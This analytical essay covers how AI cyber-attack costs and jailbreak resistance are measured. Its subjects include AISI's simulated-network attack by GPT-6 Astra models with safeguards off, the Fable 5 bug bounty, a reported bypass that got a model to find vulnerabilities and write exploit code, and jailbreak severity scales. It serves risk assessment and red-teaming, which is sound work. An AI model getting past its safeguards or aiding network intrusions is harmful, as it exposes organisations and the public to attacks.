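In December 2026, AISI published the dollar cost of an AI attack on a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the part of the network that held research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours.

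Early stopping doesn't distort these medians, because they leave out no failed searches. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs and the older one in all 11 that finished, with one more lost to an infrastructure fault. Failed searches would have been missing for Cooling Tower, one of AISI's earlier simulated networks, where AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, it could have used an average of up to 333 million tokens per success, counting the seven failures.

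The $168 covers only the tokens, at rates that Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* says are OpenAI's public ones. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. A criminal using the public version would first have to get past those safeguards, which could cost more than the attack. If that took an expert seven hours at $200 an hour, the fixed cost would be $1,400, more than eight times the token bill. Spread over attacks on 100 networks, it would add only $14 to each.

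Several other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. A faulty router setting let the models reach internal services from the start, although they had no login credentials. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The software patches predated September 2026.

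The models worked without human help or internet access, and AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's description of the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for the models' capability, but a real attack could cost more or less than $168, because the test left out some of an attacker's costs and some things that could lower them.

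All the runs were against one network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The cost therefore varied at least threefold between runs, and it probably varies much more between targets. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 63% of its easy challenges, 39% of its hard ones and none of its most difficult. Because every attempt at the most difficult challenges failed, nobody can tell from these results how much a success would cost.

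Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it possible and perhaps likely that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He cautioned that the test doesn't prove they can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

### What zero successes can rule out

When every attempt fails, the observed success rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

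(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred failures give an upper bound of about 3%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on that network, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. That figure comes from the exact formula, which is better for so few runs than the shortcut, which gives 25%.

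Even when this bound's assumptions hold, a failed search can't rule out success in a second search of the same length. If the true success rate were at the upper bound, n attempts would all fail only 5% of the time, so another n attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that an attacker with m attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, testers need about 58 × m failures in a row, or 58,000 for an attacker with 1,000 attempts.

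The bound also applies only to the methods the testers used. Suppose they try Methods A and B 1,000 times each on Goal 3, and all 2,000 attempts fail. The upper bound is then 0.15%. But Method C, which they didn't try, succeeds on that goal 1% of the time, nearly seven times the bound. A confidence interval doesn't account for this elicitation gap.

Attempts are also not independent when attackers learn from earlier ones. For example, a jailbreak might take 200 rounds of refinement to build and then always work. If 1,000 people each stop after 100 attempts, the testers will record 100,000 failures. The formula then gives an upper bound of 0.003%, even though anyone who continued past 200 rounds would succeed every time. Treating each person's whole search as one independent trial gives a bound of 0.3%, but this bound applies only to searches of 100 attempts.

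The same caution applies to hours. If a search has the same chance of success in every hour, finding nothing in 1,000 hours implies with 95% confidence that a success takes at least 334 hours on average. But the 1,000 hours could be 200 people working five hours each, and none of them would have worked long enough to build an attack like the one that took AISI's experts seven hours.

A failed search also goes out of date as attackers' tools improve. Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding software flaws, used publicly available models to look for a serious flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that at first the best model searched for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. A model available in July found it for $43, and by September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint has a commercial interest in the subject, and a single flaw can't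 show how fast search costs fall in general. Still, the first result became misleading within months, even though it was correct when the testers recorded it.

### The search for a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model had the same weights as the more restricted Mythos 5, with added classifiers to block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Before the release, Anthropic ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's headline result, that participants had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of effort. Quartz reported a broader statement from Anthropic that the US government, AISI and other outside organisations had spent thousands of hours on red teaming without finding one either.

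According to SC Media, the bounty's participants made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks. Since none found a universal jailbreak, the 3/n formula would put the chance of one at no more than 0.003% per attempt, but the attempts can't all have been independent. They came every 36 seconds on average, so many were probably automated or small variations on earlier ones.

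Anthropic also ran its own automated attacker, which had 400 turns per task and could go back and try again when the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of these tasks were simple, and said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. How reassuring that is depends on how many such tasks were tried. If an attacker failed on all 10 of 10 independent tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. If it failed on all 300 of 300, the rate could be as high as 1%.

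In the system card, Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access to the models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

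Anthropic doesn't dispute that the bypass worked, but it disputes how serious it was. When it ran the same problems on weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It says the Amazon technique got past the block on requests within that margin but did not unlock the dangerous abilities the margin is meant to protect.

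Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. The bypass it describes doesn't qualify, because it gave access to only one kind of routine defensive work. However, the definition doesn't specify how many behaviours make a wide range. Anthropic used a stricter test in an earlier bounty for a prototype of its classifiers, requiring a universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten forbidden questions. That test is easier to apply, but a jailbreak that got answers to nine of the ten would have left the reported number of universal jailbreaks at zero.

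0DIN, which runs a rival bug bounty, disputed how secure the model was, announcing that it already had eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5 before the public disclosure. 0DIN has an interest in showing that bug bounties find flaws, and the eleven jailbreaks contradict Anthropic only if at least one was universal. 0DIN also attributes the shutdown partly to a single researcher's bypass, while Anthropic attributes it to the Amazon report.

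A separate researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined the examples and rejected the claim, saying that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic also pointed out that its classifiers are separate from the model, so getting the model to stop refusing doesn't switch them off. Anthropic was judging its own product in both cases, but it cites outside support from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong.

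The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said that day that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, so the bounty's main result had not been refuted. But that result was no reason to predict that nobody would get past the safeguards at all, because the bounty had also found two narrow jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours. At that rate, if 1,000 people each spent an hour attacking the released model on the first day, they would be expected to find two more. The Amazon bypass may have been milder than the two from the bounty, in which case similar bypasses were probably even easier to find.

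Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The 99% figure is good evidence about one known method. If each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would need 69 tries for an even chance of at least one success, although Anthropic says the information from attempts that get through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The episode also prompted Anthropic and other companies to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

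Each new model requires a new search, and a shorter search supports a weaker claim. Assuming a constant rate of success, finding nothing in 100 hours would imply an average time to success of at least 33 hours, compared with 334 hours for a 1,000-hour search. Anthropic's automated attacker is limited to 400 turns, so its failures are evidence only about attacks up to that length. Measuring resistance to an attacker willing to pay for 4,000 turns would require a separate test.

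## From success rates to severity ratings and risk levels

An attack success rate measures how often attacks on a model succeed. How much harm follows also depends on how many people attack the model, how long they keep trying, what a success gives them beyond the tools they already have, and how much damage they do with it.

### Expected harm

Suppose 1,000 people each make 20 attempts to get a model's help with a crime, and every attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success. On average, about 20 of the 20,000 attempts succeed, nearly all by different people. If one person then publishes a method that works half the time and everyone uses it, the chance of failing 20 times in a row is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, so practically all 1,000 people get the model's help. The number of successful attackers rises about fiftyfold, even if testers measured the 0.1% correctly before the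 method became public.

To get from successes to harm, an analyst can multiply four quantities:

expected added harm = N × s × (q₁ − q₀) × D

N is the number of attackers, s is the share who get the model's help, and D is the average damage from one completed crime. q₁ is the chance that an attacker completes the crime with the model's help, and q₀ is the chance that the same attacker would complete it without that help. Uplift is the difference between q₁ and q₀.

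If the model's help raises the chance from q₀ = 1% to q₁ = 3% and each crime does $10 million of damage, the 20 successful attackers add 0.4 expected crimes and $4 million of expected damage. After somebody publishes the method, the expected damage is $200 million. If a free tool gives the same help, q₁ equals q₀ and the added harm is zero at any success rate.

Multiplying averages can give a badly wrong result when the quantities are correlated. Suppose 2% of the 1,000 attackers get the model's help, and the average uplift across all 1,000 would be one percentage point. The formula gives 0.2 extra crimes. But the average could consist of 20 skilled people with an uplift of 50 points each and 980 people with none. If those 20 are the ones who get past the safeguards, they commit 10 extra crimes. Safeguards that stop only unskilled attackers can therefore reduce the success rate far more than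 they reduce the harm.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the dispute over the Fable 5 bypass, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that companies and governments can discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. An assessor scores one jailbreak at a time on four axes:

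- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

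The success rate affects only part of the total. In its June outline of the scale, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak high for ease of weaponization if it works on the first or second try, and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. Prompting skill is separate from hacking skill, so a jailbreak that takes an expert prompter many hours to run could still produce work that speeds up experienced hackers. It would score low for ease and high for capability gain.

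If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy and well known it is. This matches the expected-harm formula, where zero uplift makes the product zero. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. An SQL injection, a common type of attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from ordinary tutorials.

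Anthropic's other examples include Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have provided a large capability gain, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that produces the same behaviour today is CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

The total also sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise at their discretion but can't lower. They might raise it because one output is severe enough by itself, because nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with other unfixed ones. Raising the level for a single output helps when a narrow and unreliable technique uncovers a critical flaw in widely used software, because the technique's total could still be low.

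The ban on lowering the level limits how far a developer can play down a flaw in its own product. But the developer judges the capability gain before any minimum level applies, and rating that gain as zero ends the scoring.

### A baseline that moves

Existing tools now include powerful models that anyone can download. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports on Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 full exploits in 410 runs, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos. When Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 to remove its safeguards, the model's refusal rate fell to 6%.

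An assessor rating a jailbreak of a closed model now has to ask what it lets attackers do that they couldn't already do with a freely downloadable model. The rating may fall even though attackers can do more than before, so total risk can grow while ratings stay low. The added capability also depends on the attacker. Tom's Hardware points out that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a workable level takes an enormous amount of computing power, which a large criminal group might have but a lone amateur wouldn't.

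A moving baseline can also understate two serious problems at once. Suppose two companies' models are equally good at hacking, and each has a public jailbreak. Both jailbreaks could score zero because neither adds anything for an attacker who already has the other, yet fixing both would take the capability away from attackers.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) instead uses a fixed baseline, counting harm relative to the tools attackers had in 2023, so help that has since become available everywhere would still count as harm. A fixed baseline is better for judging how much danger AI has added overall, while a moving one is better for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the choice of baseline as an open question in its *Frontier Risk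 Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

### Adding up the scores

Scores on the four axes are ordinal, so a 3 is worse than a 2 but not by any fixed amount. Adding them lets one axis make up for another. Suppose jailbreak X scores 3 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 0 on the other two axes, while jailbreak Y scores 1 on all four. Both total 4 and get the same provisional level, although X gives attackers much more help and Y is easier to find and use.

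Adding the scores is reasonable if each extra point multiplies the harm by the same factor on every axis. Expected harm is a product, and adding the logarithms of its factors is equivalent to multiplying them. The sum therefore suits a scale on which each level is several times worse than the last. With a factor of three per point, X and Y both come to 3^4, or 81 units of harm.

But suppose a point of capability gain multiplies harm by ten and a point on any other axis doubles it. X then causes 10³ × 2, or 2,000, units of harm and Y causes 10 × 2³, or 80. X is 25 times as harmful as Y, although both have the same total score. Anthropic bases its draft on its own experience of preventing misuse and on feedback from partners and government. That is a sensible start, but it can't establish that a point represents the same increase in harm on every axis.

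0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* publishes explicit weights for its own score, which runs from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors affected, and BM is the share of tested models affected. RT measures the technique's flexibility across subjects, and FD measures how dangerous its outputs are. A jailbreak that works on every model and every subject but produces nearly harmless outputs (an FD of 0.1) scores 7.3. One that works on one vendor in five, one model in ten and few subjects (an RT of 0.2), but produces outputs that are as dangerous as possible, scores only 4.25. That order may suit a company that wants to rank techniques by their reach, but a government worried about public safety would want the second jailbreak ranked higher.

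In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, assessors give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. Assessors add severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical.

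The forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should reduce offsetting between scores, because a famous and easy jailbreak can't be rated much higher if it adds little to existing tools. A jailbreak gets the maximum scope score of 3 if it works across two unrelated categories of hacking without being redesigned, which is the same score as one that works across every category. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

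### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that security teams have spent two decades learning the limits of such scores. Many organisations used CVSS to decide what to repair first, but the score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected computer, or what the organisation would lose. The article cites research that found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A US government directive has since replaced repair mandates based on CVSS with SSVC, a decision procedure that includes more of this context.

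A jailbreak rating similarly leaves out the consequences of an attack. The same technique might work on a customer-service chatbot and on an agent that controls a company's production servers, with very different results. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that Microsoft recommends judging an incident's severity by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone.

Much of this criticism concerns how people used CVSS, and a common scale can still be useful for communication. Resilient Cyber calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation, and Anthropic concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect. Alternatives to CVSS have gaps too. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, but not how much harm that would do to a particular organisation.

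An equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks would need records of what real attackers do. Anthropic has some from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It identified 13,873 actions across these accounts and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. These records could help estimate how attackers behave after getting a model's help, but they cover only the attackers Anthropic caught.

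Resilient Cyber also doubts that companies should maintain the scale used to rate their own products. It would prefer that an organisation such as OWASP do so. OWASP is a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, and the article's author is a founding member of that project. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government set up its own process to collect jailbreak reports, assess their severity and decide how to respond. An outside assessor would be most useful for judging capability gain, the axis on which a developer benefits most from a low score.

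### Rating a jailbreak and rating a model

Rating individual jailbreaks doesn't rate the model as a whole. An empty list may mean only that few people have looked. One model might have a CJS-4 jailbreak that its developer fixes within hours, while another has fifty CJS-1 jailbreaks that stay open for months. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. With that many available, fixing the most severe one would do little to hinder an attacker.

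Testers can instead use a success rate to measure a model's safeguards as a whole. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will break the safeguards, for each of 54 models. On requests for help with chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Readers can use these rates to compare models, but the rates don't measure how much a real attacker would gain from each break or how long the successful methods would keep working.

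### Anthropic's 2025 argument for its safeguards

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic tried to judge a whole system, including how quickly the company could repair it. Anthropic argued that its protections against AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons met its own standard, which requires robustness to persistent attempts at misuse. The company considered it impossible to quantify the risk in a way grounded in real-world statistics, so it interpreted the standard qualitatively, as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them.

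Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build such a weapon. It thinks the most important path is a universal jailbreak that anyone can find online and that preserves most of the model's ability. Its main evidence that these jailbreaks are hard to discover comes from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

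The jailbroken answers were also worse than an unrestricted model's. They contained about 69% as many of the expected details across the eight questions, although on one question they contained slightly more. Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they might have got more detail by continuing. It also warns that the released classifiers could be less robust than the earlier version used in the challenge, because they are smaller and aim for fewer false alarms.

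From this and other evidence, Anthropic estimates that a highly effective public jailbreak will be available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer. It gives reasons for the estimate but no calculation. Anthropic can often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days. If fixes took five days on average and no two jailbreaks overlapped, the estimate would imply a new public jailbreak every 25 to 50 days, or less often.

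The protection this gives depends on how attackers use the model. An attacker who needs advice every day for two months would be unable to get it at least 80% of the time, but one who can ask every question in one sitting only has to wait for the next jailbreak, which in this example would arrive within about seven weeks. Anthropic recognises that an attacker might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help. It considers this less likely and excludes it from the main analysis, though it says the safeguards also reduce this risk.

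The report covers six other routes, including private jailbreaks, stolen model weights and the abuse of exemptions for trusted customers. Anthropic judges each unlikely but gives no probabilities. If each had an independent 5% chance of occurring in a year, the chance of at least one occurring would be 26%, so readers need to know roughly what "unlikely" means before accepting the overall conclusion.

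### Safety cases that estimate harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) proposes a quantitative one, in which a hypothetical developer measures how much effort red teamers need to get past the safeguards, then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how much misuse the safeguards would prevent.

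As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 people a year would like a model's help with an attack, the help adds 0.2 percentage points to each person's chance of success, and a successful attack does $100 million of damage. Without safeguards, the expected added harm is $200 million a year. If red teamers need 50 hours to break the safeguards, and 5% of attackers would persist that long and break them, the expected harm falls to $10 million a year. That would pass if the developer had set a limit of $20 million.

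Red teaming provides only the 50 hours. The share of attackers who would persist has to come from another source, and if it is 15% instead of 5%, the expected harm is $30 million and the system fails. If the number of attackers, the share who succeed, the uplift and the damage could each independently be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of about nine.

If someone published a working jailbreak, the 50 hours would shrink to minutes, and expected harm would return to $200 million a year until the developer fixed it. Ten days at that rate would add about $5.5 million, more than half of what the developer had expected for the year. The developer therefore has to keep updating the estimate after release, and how quickly it fixes jailbreaks may matter as much as how hard the first one was to find.

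*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) uses estimates of this kind for nine hacking scenarios. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between, and their confidence still varied greatly. The researchers also had language models estimate uplift, and one expert checked those estimates for implausible values. With inputs like these, the final dollar figure deserves little trust by itself. Its advantage over a word such as "unlikely" is that critics can change one input and see whether the conclusion still holds.

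### Capability thresholds

Developers' published safety frameworks generally rely on capability thresholds. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains, a developer identifies the main risks, sets capability levels that require extra scrutiny or safeguards, and tests whether a model has reached them. If the model has reached one and could enable serious harm without further protection, the developer adds safeguards before deploying it. Every member of the forum has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

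Capability and safeguard tests inform different parts of this decision. The simulated network attack that AISI ran with safeguards off is evidence about whether the models have crossed a threshold for hacking. Judging whether the public versions are safe enough requires separate tests of the safeguards.

Most thresholds are descriptions in words. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. No benchmark score corresponds exactly to significant assistance, so someone has to judge whether the test results amount to it. To limit the damage from a wrong judgement, Anthropic also applies the stronger safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. A model can therefore still get those safeguards after weak elicitation, provided that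 the people deciding recognise how weak it was.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and to explain how they will use these tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Developers have considerable freedom in choosing the tiers. METR (2025) published an example framework based mainly on the Code, with sample wording and blank sections for companies to complete. METR warns that the example may not fully comply with the Code and says it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

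New laws are making companies' AI safety frameworks more important by including them in reporting requirements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to find out what each one commits the company to do. Even a framework with precise commitments has to include a decision about how much risk a model's benefits justify. The Frontier Model Forum says settling this will require public discussion and input from many groups, as well as better tests.
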